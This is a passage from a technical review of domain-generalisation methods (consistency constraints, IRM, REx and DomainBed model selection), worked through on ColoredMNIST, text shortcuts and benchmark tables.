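on the changed pairs. For any two-class model, it follows from Pinsker's inequality that the predicted probabilities on those pairs differ on average by at most √(γ/(2r)).

The table shows the ideal model for MBDG's default margin of 0.025 and the standard training pool, in which colour agrees with 85% of the labels. Like MBDG, the model learns only from the labels of the original images.

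| Copies that change colour | Divergence allowed on changed pairs | Probability of the label indicated by shape, if colour agrees | The same, if colour conflicts | Accuracy on −90% domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 81% | 68% | 75% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 88% | 57% | 75% |
| 5% | 0.50 | 91% | 47% | 10% |
| 2% | 1.25 | 94% | 35% | 10% |

The model switches to shape when about 6% of the copies change colour. In the last row, the limit has no effect because the unconstrained ERM model has a divergence of only 0.96 on the changed pairs. Reducing the margin to a tenth of its default would lower the threshold to about 0.6%.

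The effect of a fixed penalty depends on the rate in a similar way. The ideal model begins to follow shape at a weight of about 0.11/r, which is 0.22 when half of the copies change colour and 1.1 when a tenth do. Huang and colleagues list a weight of 1,000 for the adversarial scheme and 100 for random colours in their appendix, a difference that is at least in the expected direction. The weight of 1,000 is outside the range of 0.2 to 100 in their main text.

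In the two-bit model, the default constraint succeeds and augmented ERM fails when the rate of colour changes is between 6% and 29%. If MUNIT changed colours at a rate in this range, that alone could explain much of MBDG's 41-point advantage over augmented ERM on the −90% domain, but Robey and colleagues do not report the rate. MUNIT may also have produced colours that the classifier could tell apart from the originals, which would also hurt augmented ERM.

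### Copies that look different from the originals

In the two-bit model, randomly recoloured copies are red or green with equal probability. According to their appendix, Huang and colleagues instead drew the brightness of each of the three colour channels uniformly between 0 and 255, so a copy could be purple, grey or pale blue and was almost never pure red or pure green.

This probably explains why augmentation failed in that experiment. As with grey copies, the most accurate rule follows colour on pure red and pure green images, where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, and follows shape on all the others. Every test image is pure red or pure green, so the rule follows colour on all of them and scores 10%. Augmented ERM scored 29.6%, slightly below plain ERM, while DAIR scored 73.1% with the same copies.

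Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A direct test would repeat the experiment with copies that are only red or green. Pooled agreement would then be 65%, and the ideal augmented model would predict from shape. If the network still failed, the cause would more likely be its tendency to rely on easily learned features than the appearance of the copies.

The constraint removes the separate rule for pure colours, although it may never directly compare a red digit with a green one. A red 3 and a green 3 of identical shape have the same purple copy. Each must receive the same prediction as that copy, so they must receive the same prediction as each other. The same argument applies to grey copies, so requiring each digit and its grey copy to have the same prediction raises the ideal accuracy from 10% to 75%.

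Such a chain exists only if the originals share copies. If red digits produced only reddish copies and green digits only greenish ones, a model could satisfy every constraint and still use colour. Real digits also differ slightly in shape, so a network has to generalise from one chain to another.

Yang and colleagues use a formal version of this condition, called expansion, in a theorem on classification. They call two images neighbours if both can be altered to produce the same image. Expansion applies to any group of images that makes up no more than half of a class. Adding the group's neighbours from that class must make it at least c times as large, where c is greater than 1. If reddish and greenish images had no altered copies in common, they would violate this condition, because the smaller colour group in a class would gain no neighbours of the other colour.

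With K classes, N labelled examples and enough expansion, their bound on the classifier's extra error is roughly proportional to

√(K log K / N + Kμ / min(c − 1, 1)).

A classifier can meet the consistency requirement on a separate set of unlabelled images and still give different answers for copies of a new image. Here μ is the highest probability of this among all classifiers that meet the requirement. More unlabelled images reduce μ, so the number of labels needed depends mainly on the number of classes rather than the complexity of the network. The theorem assumes that the true class is a fixed function of the image, so it does not cover the noisy labels of ColoredMNIST.

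### The advantage with limited data

Consistency can also help when the spurious feature is merely irrelevant. In Yang and colleagues' linear regression, described earlier, exact consistency removes the k directions that the copies alter. Augmented ERM has an extra expected error of mσ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, N is the number of original examples and m measures how much noise the model fits in those directions.

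The saving arises because each free weight in least squares adds σ²/N to the expected error by fitting noise. Exact consistency requires the model's weights to give zero when applied to the difference between any copy and its original, which removes k free weights. The constraint still allows the true weights because the alterations don't change the outcome.

Augmented ERM keeps all the free weights. The copies provide some evidence that the altered directions are irrelevant, but each copy repeats the noisy label of its original, so the noise does not average out as it would with new examples. Suppose each example has one copy, in which an irrelevant feature is b times its original value. If that feature is uncorrelated with the others in the sample, it contributes

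(1 + b)² / [2(1 + b²)]

to m. The contribution is 0.9 if the copy doubles the feature, 0.5 if it sets the feature to zero, and 0 if it reverses the sign. If the feature instead takes a fresh random value of similar size in each of α copies, the contribution is about 1/(1 + α), so augmented ERM approaches consistency training as the copies multiply.

The experiment on CIFAR-100 photographs shows the same tendency. Consistency training was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than augmented ERM with one copy per image, but only 1.0 point more accurate with 15. Yang and colleagues also predict this pattern for networks with one hidden layer, where the bound for augmented ERM improves with more copies until the unaltered directions become the main source of error.

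*Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (Dong, 2023) describes the result as dimension reduction in the space of functions. Dong also co-authored the paper by Yang and colleagues. On this view, the constraint leaves fewer functions to fit to the data, whereas augmentation adds examples without excluding any function in advance.

This advantage is unlikely to explain the large gaps on ColoredMNIST. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/N. With 20 irrelevant features, noise of variance 1 and copies that double those features, the gap between the methods is about 0.36 with 50 examples but less than 0.0004 with 50,000. The theorem also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the inputs, but in ColoredMNIST colour is related to the noise.

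A separate result of Yang and colleagues covers a spurious feature of this kind. They divide the input into invariant features, which determine the label apart from noise, and environmental features, which may depend on the label and its noise differently in the training and test domains. The copies change only the environmental features, and together they vary all of them. With enough data, a model trained with exact consistency then has an error in the new domain of order σ²d_iv/N, where d_iv is the number of invariant features. This error rate holds even if the environmental features' relation to the label reverses, because the model gives those features no weight.

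The proof shows that augmented ERM has a higher expected error, by at least a positive amount that grows with the size of the environmental features in the new domain. This part of the proof assumes that those features are unrelated to the label noise in the new domain, as they would be if colours were random there, so it does not cover a reversal such as the −90% domain. Unlike this proof, DAIR's regression shows that the extra error can remain with unlimited data.

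Yang and colleagues also study augmented copies whose correct labels have changed. Augmented ERM trains on the old labels for these copies, which causes an error that more data does not remove. A consistency penalty that uses only the originals' labels can reach the optimum, but in their proof the penalty's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so with unlimited data the method becomes plain ERM on the originals. That works in their example because it has no spurious feature, but on ColoredMNIST plain ERM would rely on colour.

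### When the two methods coincide

A consistency penalty changes nothing if augmented ERM has already found a consistent model. If a model has the lowest possible augmented loss and gives every image and its copy the same prediction, its penalty is zero, so it also minimises the loss plus the penalty at any penalty weight. This may be why consistency penalties added nothing when the training copies of rotated digits covered the full circle.

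The next table compares the ideal accuracies on the −90% domain for different kinds of copies, starting from the standard pool with 85% colour agreement. The originals stay in the training set in every case, and the constraint is exact.

| Copies | Augmented ERM | Exact consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Crops or flips that leave colour unchanged | 10% | 10% |
| One in ten switches between red and green | 10% | 75% |
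| Fresh colour that agrees with the label 90% of the time | 10% | 75% |
| All grey, or random shades that are never pure red or green | 10% | 75% |
| Half switch between red and green | 75% | 75% |
| All switch between red and green | 75% | 75% |

The two ideal models are identical in the last row and after training only on uniformly recoloured copies. When half of the copies switch, the models make the same decisions, but the augmented model's confidence still varies with colour. A regression has no decision threshold, so such a difference directly changes its predictions. This is why augmented ERM had a higher test error than DAIR with the a = 0 copies.

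The methods also have the same result in the first row, where both fail. If no copy changes the colour, a model that relies entirely on colour satisfies the constraint perfectly, so giving the penalty more weight doesn't help.

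## Can invariance be learned from the training domains alone?

A consistency constraint works only if the altered copies change the colour, so someone has to supply the recolouring or train a model to do it. Methods based on cross-domain invariance need no copies and instead use the domain labels, which ERM discards when it pools the data. In ColoredMNIST, colour agrees with the recorded label at different rates in the two training domains, while shape agrees at the same rate in both. A method that looks for such differences could reject colour even if the engineer never suspected it.

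### One final layer for every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues define it as a constrained problem:

minimise, over Φ and w, the sum of R(w∘Φ, e) over the training domains, subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training domain.

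With squared error or logarithmic loss, the best classifier predicts the average label for each value of the features. The constraint therefore requires images with the same features to have the same average label in every training domain where those features occur.

In a regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, an input x₁ has variance v, the target is y = x₁ + noise of variance v, and a second input is x₂ = y + noise of variance 1. One training domain has v = 10 and the other has v = 20. Regressing y on x₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. Regressing y on x₂ alone gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, and the coefficients also differ between domains when both inputs are used. If the coefficients must match across domains, the only useful predictor left is the one that uses x₁, the cause of y, alone.

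The next table applies the same test to the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST.

| What the representation keeps | Best prediction in the +90% domain | Best prediction in the +80% domain | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% for the label indicated by colour | 80% | No |
| Colour and shape, when they conflict | 25% for the label indicated by shape | 43% | No |
| Shape | 75% for the label indicated by shape | 75% | Yes |
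| Nothing | 50% for either label | 50% | Yes |

Shape has a lower risk than an empty representation, so IRM should choose it.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve because checking each constraint means solving another optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty in three steps:

1. They restrict w to linear classifiers and consider penalising the distance between w and the best classifier for each domain. This fails in the regression example. If the representation shrinks x₂ almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous weight, so the penalty jumps just before x₂ disappears.
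2. They measure the slope of the risk at w instead. The slope is zero when w is optimal, and it changes smoothly as x₂ fades out.
3. They fix w at the number 1 and train only Φ, which now produces the prediction itself. Otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by scaling Φ down and w up, without changing any prediction.

The result is the practical method, IRMv1, which minimises

sum over e of [R(Φ, e) + λ × (slope of R(w × Φ, e) in w, at w = 1)²].

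The penalty tests whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a common factor would improve its predictions in any one domain. For a two-class model with logarithmic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, evaluated at 1, is the average of h × (p − y), where h is the predicted log-odds of label 1, p is the corresponding probability and y is the recorded label, 0 or 1.

A model that uses only colour would learn from the pooled data to be 85% confident, which is a log-odds of 1.73. Its slope is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the +90% domain, where it is underconfident, and +0.087 in the +80% domain, where it is overconfident. A model that uses only shape is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both domains, so both its slopes are zero.

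These violations are small, so λ has to be large. The ideal ERM model, which uses both clues, has a squared slope of only 0.0033 in each domain, but using shape alone raises the average loss from 0.354 to 0.562. Shape alone has the lower total only if λ exceeds about 62, although the best compromise between the two models starts to follow shape when λ reaches about 22.

The squared slope is also hard to estimate from a small batch, because squaring a noisy estimate adds its variance. For the ideal ERM model, this added variance would be about as large as the true penalty in batches of around 100 images. Arjovsky and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying slopes from two separate batches, but the estimate is still noisy.

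### Equal risks and extrapolated domains

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the risks themselves. Their main method, V-REx, minimises

sum over e of R(f, e) + β × variance of the risks R(f, e).

A model that classifies by colour errs on 10% of the images in one training domain and 20% in the other, while a model that recognises digit shapes perfectly errs on 25% in both. The colour model's log-loss risks are 0.336 and 0.509, and the shape model's is 0.562 in both domains. With a large enough β, the V-REx objective is lower for the shape model, which has a higher average risk but the same risk in each domain.

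Equal training risks matter because the risk in a mixture of domains is the weighted average of their risks. Ordinary worst-case training allows only positive weights, so on ColoredMNIST it covers colour agreements from 80% to 90%. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights, which extend the range beyond the training domains. Eight times the +80% domain minus seven times the +90% domain has a colour agreement of 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. This is exactly the −90% domain, so for any predictor f,

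R(f, −90%) = 8 × R(f, +80%) − 7 × R(f, +90%).

If the training risks are equal, the test risk must equal them too. For the colour rule, the formula gives a test error of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%.

Minimax REx, the other version of REx, minimises the largest weighted sum of the training risks, with weights that add up to 1 and cannot fall below a chosen negative number. In the two-bit model, the ideal predictor starts to follow shape when this lower limit drops below −0.5, and it ignores colour completely at −3. With V-REx, the predictor starts to follow shape at a β of about 47 but never completely ignores colour at any finite β, because the variance penalty becomes very weak as the risks approach each other.

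*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) argues that V-REx lacked theoretical support and penalises the square root of the variance of the risks instead. With two domains, that square root is half the absolute difference between the risks, so the objective is equivalent to minimax REx.

Equal risk is the wrong target when some domains are inherently noisier. In the regression example, the correct predictor has a squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalises it but IRM does not. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and V-REx did poorly on their versions of such tasks.

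V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of images also differed between domains. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of ColoredMNIST with different proportions of classes, digits or colour shades in each training domain, and tried 340 random hyperparameter settings at each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was strong, no setting of IRM beat chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials on the three variants, so a randomly chosen setting would usually have failed with either method.

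### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues ran each method ten times on ColoredMNIST. Krueger and colleagues then reused their hyperparameters and changed only the penalty. The last column below uses the −90% score, as before, to estimate how often the model followed shape when shape and colour conflicted.

| Method | Training domains | −90% domain | Conflicts decided by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
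| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | 11% |
| Worst training domain | 88.9% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Minimax REx | 72.4% | 66.1% | 86% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | 88% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% | 90% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% | 97% |

Both methods worked almost as well as removing colour from the images. IRM's test score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the table does not show a clear difference between IRM and either form of REx. IRM's predictions were not perfectly invariant, because the relation between prediction and label still differed between domains for its most confident outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images that produced such outputs.

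The settings behind these scores were tuned on the test domain, and IRM's advantage disappears when they are tuned using only the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues do not explain how they chose λ for ColoredMNIST, although in their synthetic regressions they chose it using one of the training domains. Krueger and colleagues say that tuning on the test domain is inappropriate for domain generalisation.

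### More spurious features than domains

ColoredMNIST has two training domains and only one spurious feature. Suppose each digit also had a coloured border that agreed with the recorded label in 80% of the first domain and 90% of the second, the reverse of the rates for the digit's colour. Each colour's relationship to the label would change between domains, but the number of colours indicating label 1 would have the same relationship to the label in both. When the two colours indicate the same label, they are right in 97% of cases (0.72 / 0.74) in either domain. When they conflict, the count gives no information about the label.

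A model that used this count together with shape would satisfy IRM's constraint exactly and have equal risks, scoring 91.5% in both training domains. If each colour agreed with only 10% of the labels at test time, it would score 14.5%. A third training domain in which each colour agreed with 80% of the labels would expose the problem, because the count would then be right in only 94% of cases where the colours match.

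*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this for linear models. In its setting, the label shifts the averages of some Gaussian features in the same way in every domain and shifts the averages of d other features differently in each. Under mild conditions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d training domains. With d or fewer, some representation that uses the unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. If the unstable features are predictive enough, a model using only those features can beat the best invariant predictor on the training domains. The paper extends these results to REx and similar methods.

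Other analyses also require many domains. Zhou and colleagues' sufficient condition needs at least one more domain than there are spurious dimensions. A theorem by Krueger and colleagues uses three different interventions on every input variable.

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar result, which they call pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. The number of domains needed also depends on how many ways the spurious features vary, not on the number of pixels. A change of stain affects every pixel of a slide but might involve only a few independent changes. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that fewer domains can suffice when the spurious variation has a simple structure. However, hospitals may also differ in their scanners, patients and sample preparation, and two hospitals would provide only one comparison, in which all of these could differ at once.

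### Passing the test without being invariant

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty tests only whether rescaling all the outputs would lower the risk. Arjovsky and colleagues recognised that a predictor could pass this test without being invariant, and asked whether such a predictor could also have a low enough risk to be chosen. Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can choose one even in the two-bit problem, and can then generalise worse than ERM.

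One example is their variant with 10% label noise and colour agreements of 80% and 75%. With squared error and labels coded as +1 and −1, the ideal IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.956 when both shape and colour point to the positive label and 0.294 when only shape does. In both training domains, the first output is too high and the second is too low, but the errors cancel in the slope. This predictor has a lower training loss than one that uses shape alone (0.16 against 0.18), so IRMv1 selects it.

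This predictor's decisions still follow shape, but its confidence depends heavily on colour. If colour agrees with only 20% of the labels at test time, the predictor's loss is 0.35, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for shape alone. Adding training domains with other levels of agreement between colour and label would not help, because the slope changes linearly with the agreement. If it is zero at two different levels, it is zero at all of them.

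In the two-bit problem with squared error, such false solutions exist only if label noise is below about 14.6%. At the standard noise level of 25%, the only predictors with no penalty are the one that uses shape alone and the one that always outputs zero. V-REx also rejects the false solution in the example, because that solution's risks differ between the two training domains (0.151 and 0.167).

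Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, use a stricter definition of invariance, which requires the whole distribution of the label given the features, not just its average, to be the same in every domain. With two classes, the average determines the distribution, so the two definitions coincide on ColoredMNIST. In the regression example, the stricter definition would reject the correct predictor because the noise differs between domains. Müller and colleagues also point out that there may be no invariant relation if unmeasured causes of the label vary between domains.

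A predictor that is invariant on the training images may behave differently elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and matches the ERM predictor everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious features, the region where it matches ERM can contain less than one in a trillion training examples, so the invariance penalty is almost zero. If the test domain is far enough from the training domains, nearly all its examples fall in that region, and the predictor is wrong on almost every example when a strong correlation reverses.

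This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. The construction also requires test examples that look different from the training examples. The −90% domain contains the same kinds of red and green digits as the training domains, in different proportions, so the construction cannot explain a failure there. It is more relevant to test data from a hospital with an unfamiliar stain.

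### Memorisation and the starting point

A large network can also remove both penalties by memorising the training labels. If it assigns a probability close to 100% to every recorded label, the risk and the slope are close to zero in every training domain, whatever features it uses for new images. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues therefore warn in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) that very large models may satisfy IRM's penalty without generalising better.

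The original IRM network did not memorise its training images, since its training accuracy of 70.8% was below the 75% available from shape alone. Stopping training early or limiting the network's flexibility makes memorisation harder, but if a network does memorise the images, a penalty computed on them is a poor measure of invariance.

Training can also fail at the other extreme, where the network outputs zero for every image and so has no IRMv1 penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its starting point. In the two-bit model, if a predictor uses only shape and starts with an output of zero, a λ above about 16 makes the total loss fall slightly, rise and then fall again as the predictor becomes more confident. Gradient descent can therefore stop near zero. The ideal model needs a λ of about 22 before it follows shape, so a penalty strong enough to be useful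 also makes this failure possible.

Starting with ordinary ERM and raising λ later is a natural way to avoid this problem. In the two-bit model, the ideal predictor moves gradually from following colour to following shape as λ rises. With a real network, however, the outcome can depend on the timing. The network may not yet have learned to recognise digits if the penalty becomes strong too soon, and may already have memorised them if the penalty becomes strong too late.

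### How different must the domains be?

If both training domains had a colour agreement of 85%, no comparison between them could reveal that colour was unstable. Zhou and colleagues study how much the domains must differ. In linear models where the label shifts the spurious features by a different amount in each domain, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

1 / (number of domains × γ²),

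where γ measures the largest difference between domains, provided that the domains vary every spurious direction. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, whereas halving the number of domains only doubles it.

They also varied the difference in colour-flip probabilities between the training domains of ColoredMNIST. They report accuracies above 75%, so their labels cannot have the standard amount of noise, and their scores are not comparable with the original scores.

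| Difference between domains | Training images | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 82.0% | 83.5% | 54% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 88.5% | 90.0% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 76% | 84% |

Zhou and colleagues take these results as evidence that IRM needs diverse domains. But IRM's advantage over ERM in the worst group rose only from 7 points with identical domains to 8 points with very different ones. Identical domains have no instability to detect, so the advantage there must have had another source, such as a general regularising effect of the penalty. ERM's worst-group accuracy rose by 22 points even though ERM ignores domain labels, so most of the improvement seems to come from changes in the pooled data.

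The same problem affects their results on photographs. On Waterbirds, they use weaker shared bias as a proxy for greater diversity. When the bias was weakened, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86%, but ERM's rose from 68% to 84%, so IRM's lead shrank from 6 points to 2.

When features are available separately, an engineer can check each one's stability by computing its correlation with the label in every training domain and comparing the highest value with the lowest. In ColoredMNIST, colour's correlation with the label is 0.8 in one training domain and 0.6 in the other, while shape's is 0.5 in both, so the check identifies colour as the unstable feature. With raw pixels, a network must first learn features that separate colour from shape.

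Even when the domains differ sufficiently, searching for the stable feature may be impractical. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search could find this feature from a moderate number of examples, but any efficient algorithm that found it would also solve another problem that they assume to be hard. The construction needs only two domains. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. The theorem concerns worst cases and depends on the hardness assumption, so it does not imply that colour is hard to find in ColoredMNIST.

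### Using the order of the data instead of domain labels

Domain labels are hard to assign when conditions change gradually, as daylight does for an outdoor robot. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses only the order in which the data were collected. It trains a network to perform its task and to produce features in which a statistical detector can't find changes over time. Most training pipelines shuffle the data first, which would destroy the order this method needs.

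For a change in how features relate to labels, the detector works as follows:

1. For each new example, it measures the distance to the most similar example seen so far with the same label.
2. It ranks this distance among the corresponding distances for the other examples with that label. If nothing is changing, every rank is equally likely.
3. It places imaginary bets against the ranks being random. The winnings tend to stay small if nothing changes and can grow quickly if something does.

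Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of a smooth version of these winnings. In one of Majumdar's examples, a simulated robot learns from demonstrations with three slightly different combinations of table and bowl colours. The detector reacts to a change in colours when given the raw images or the features learned by ERM, but not when given those learned by the new method.

On ColoredMNIST, an engineer could present the +90% domain followed by the +80% domain. Among images with label 1, the share of red digits would fall from 90% to 80%, while the share with the matching shape would stay at 75%. In principle, hiding this change requires discarding colour. But a detector based on distances to similar examples might miss it, because both colours are common in both domains and every image would still have close neighbours.

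The method also assumes that the useful features of each class have the same distribution in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this kind of matching suits ColoredMNIST because the mix of digits doesn't change between domains. If the later images of label 1 contained more 9s and fewer 5s, a detector could react to the digits' shapes, and training would then discourage the network from using those shapes.

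### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on text. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. ERM and IRM therefore had the same features and the same adjustable weights, and the small number of weights limited memorisation.

The tests used Amazon book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, with three sources of spurious correlation:

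- Label-generated: inserted words agreed with the label in 70% of one training domain and 90% of the other, and never in the test.
- Confounding: a hidden variable influenced the label, and the inserted words revealed that variable with 99% or 90% reliability. The test reversed their meaning.
- Selection: the training sets contained 70% or 90% of texts in which an existing feature matched the label, and the test contained only mismatches.

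The table gives test accuracy for ERM, followed by IRM.

| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM improved every score, and the improvement tended to be larger when the training domains differed more. Even a small difference was often enough for IRM to begin to reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut. The label-generated case, which is the closest to ColoredMNIST, produced some of the largest gains.

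IRM also helped with a correlation already present in the data. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of professions, such as physicians and nurses, from short biographies. They selected the training texts so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of one domain and 80% of the other, then reversed this correlation in the test set. Across ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where other clues in the text were weaker. For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy was still only 47% with IRM.

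Results were weaker when the shortcut had a meaning of its own. The researchers inserted one actor's name mainly into positive film reviews and another's mainly into negative ones. With ERM, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. IRM reduced this drop to 14.6 points at a weight of λ = 10 and 4.9 points at λ = 100. Accuracy over all the test conditions rose slightly from 73.9% to 74.5% at λ = 10, but fell to 70.4% at λ = 100. Part of the apparent reduction in the drop at λ = 100 came from opposite effects in the two classes cancelling out.

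In all these experiments, the researchers built domains that differed in the strength of a known shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on language inference in which IRM helped little when the domains were ordinary genres of text, but more when researchers built the domains to differ in a known bias. Grunenwald and colleagues also did not test language models whose internal features change during training.

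An engineer without test data would also have had trouble recognising IRM's advantage. ERM was more accurate on held-out data from the training domains in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, so anyone choosing between the methods by that accuracy would have picked ERM every time.

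## How much of the reported gap depends on how models are selected?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed benchmark to compare methods under equal conditions. In their results, IRM scores either 65.2% or 10.1% on the −90% domain of ColoredMNIST, depending on which images they use to choose its hyperparameters. They argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, and that a method with no rule for doing so is incomplete. Part of any reported gap between ERM and a constrained method may therefore come from the selection rule.

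### The DomainBed protocol

The first release of DomainBed has seven datasets. Two consist of MNIST digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other, and five contain photographs or drawings of objects and animals. ColoredMNIST is the only one in which the relation between image and label changes by design. In the other six, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expect the domain to affect mainly how the images look.

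For each algorithm and each held-out domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings. They trained on 80% of each training domain and kept the other 20% for selection. They then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so the error bars include luck in the search. This took 45,900 networks. They compared three selection rules:

1. Training-domain validation pools the held-back images from the training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
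2. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains each setting several times, leaving out a different training domain each time, and averages the accuracy on the domains left out. The engineer retrains the best setting on all the training domains. This assumes that the domains are random draws from a common population.
3. Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test domain. It considers only the final checkpoint of each of the 20 runs, to limit how much it learns about that domain.

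Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark a method, and they ask researchers to label such results clearly.

### The case for ERM

Under training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, was the best of the eight specialised algorithms and averaged 67.2%. Under the other two selection rules, the best algorithm led ERM by 0.9 and 0.5 points. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home, which contains household and office objects in four visual styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong results to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. Some earlier gains over ERM may therefore have reflected a weak baseline.

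The case against relying on oracle scores is strongest for an engineer who has no data from the new domain and so cannot select models that way. An engineer who does have labelled test images can add them to the training set, which is simpler than using them to tune IRM. DomainBed's oracle uses a fifth of the test domain. If the domains are of equal size, adding those images to the ColoredMNIST training set and counting each one twice would make them 20% of the pool. Colour agreement would then fall from 85% to 70%, and the most accurate rule on the pool would follow shape.

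However, the seven-dataset average is weak evidence about how algorithms handle reversed correlations, which occur in only one of the datasets. With oracle selection, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on ColoredMNIST but trailed it by an average of 1.8 points on the other six, so their overall averages were nearly equal. The comparison also does not test consistency constraints on altered copies, because none of the eight algorithms imposes one.

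### ColoredMNIST under each rule

The table gives the accuracies from the first release of DomainBed. The columns show the held-out domain.

| Selection rule | Method | +90% | +80% | −90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training-domain validation | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
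| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

All three selection rules use the same random search, so each could have picked the IRM settings that largely ignored colour, but only oracle selection picked them. A later release shows the same pattern. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) reproduces its figures for the −90% domain. With oracle selection, ERM scores 28.7%, IRM 58.5% and V-REx 55.2%. With training-domain validation, all three methods score between 10.0% and 10.2%.

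A network that gives every image the same label scores about 50%, so an oracle score near 50% may not reflect any use of shape. This applies to MMD, another method that matches features across domains, which reached 50.2% on −90% in the first release, 20 points above ERM.

### Why held-back training data favour colour

When −90% is the test domain, the validation images come from the +90% and +80% domains, where following colour gives the right label 85% of the time and following shape does so 75% of the time. A model that follows shape in a share s of the conflicts between the two clues scores 10 + 65s per cent on the −90% domain, by the earlier formula, and 85 − 10s per cent in validation.

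For each point of validation accuracy that a model loses by relying on shape, it gains 6.5 points in the test domain. An IRM model that scores 65.2% on −90% would have a validation accuracy of about 76.5%, so any candidate that still relies on colour would be selected over it. Collecting more validation images from the same two domains would only make this choice more certain. Picking the model with the lowest validation accuracy would not work either, because a network that has learned nothing scores even lower.

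The same problem affects the choice of when to strengthen the penalty during training. Shahtalebi and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to time the increase without representative test data.

When the test domain is +90% or +80%, the held-back images include some from −90%. Colour is a weaker clue than shape in these held-back images, as it is in the training images, so models that rely on shape get higher validation accuracy.

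### Why leaving out a domain can favour a network that has learned nothing

Leave-one-domain-out selection tests each setting on an unfamiliar domain, which seems better suited to the problem. But ColoredMNIST has only two training domains, so each cross-validation model trains on only one, and colour predicts the label better than shape within any single domain.

Suppose +80% is the test domain. A model trained on +90% learns the usual colour rule and scores 10% when validated on −90%, and a model trained on −90% learns the reversed rule and also scores 10% when validated on +90%. A setting under which the model learns well therefore gets a cross-validation score of about 10%, while one under which it barely learns gets about 50%. The next table gives the expected scores for all three test domains and ERM's test accuracy in the later release of DomainBed, which Robey and colleagues use as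 their baseline.

| Test domain | Cross-validation score if the models follow colour | If they give every image the same label | If they follow shape | ERM's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | 15% | 50% | 75% | 50.0% |
| +80% | 10% | 50% | 75% | 50.1% |
| −90% | 85% | 50% | 75% | 10.0% |

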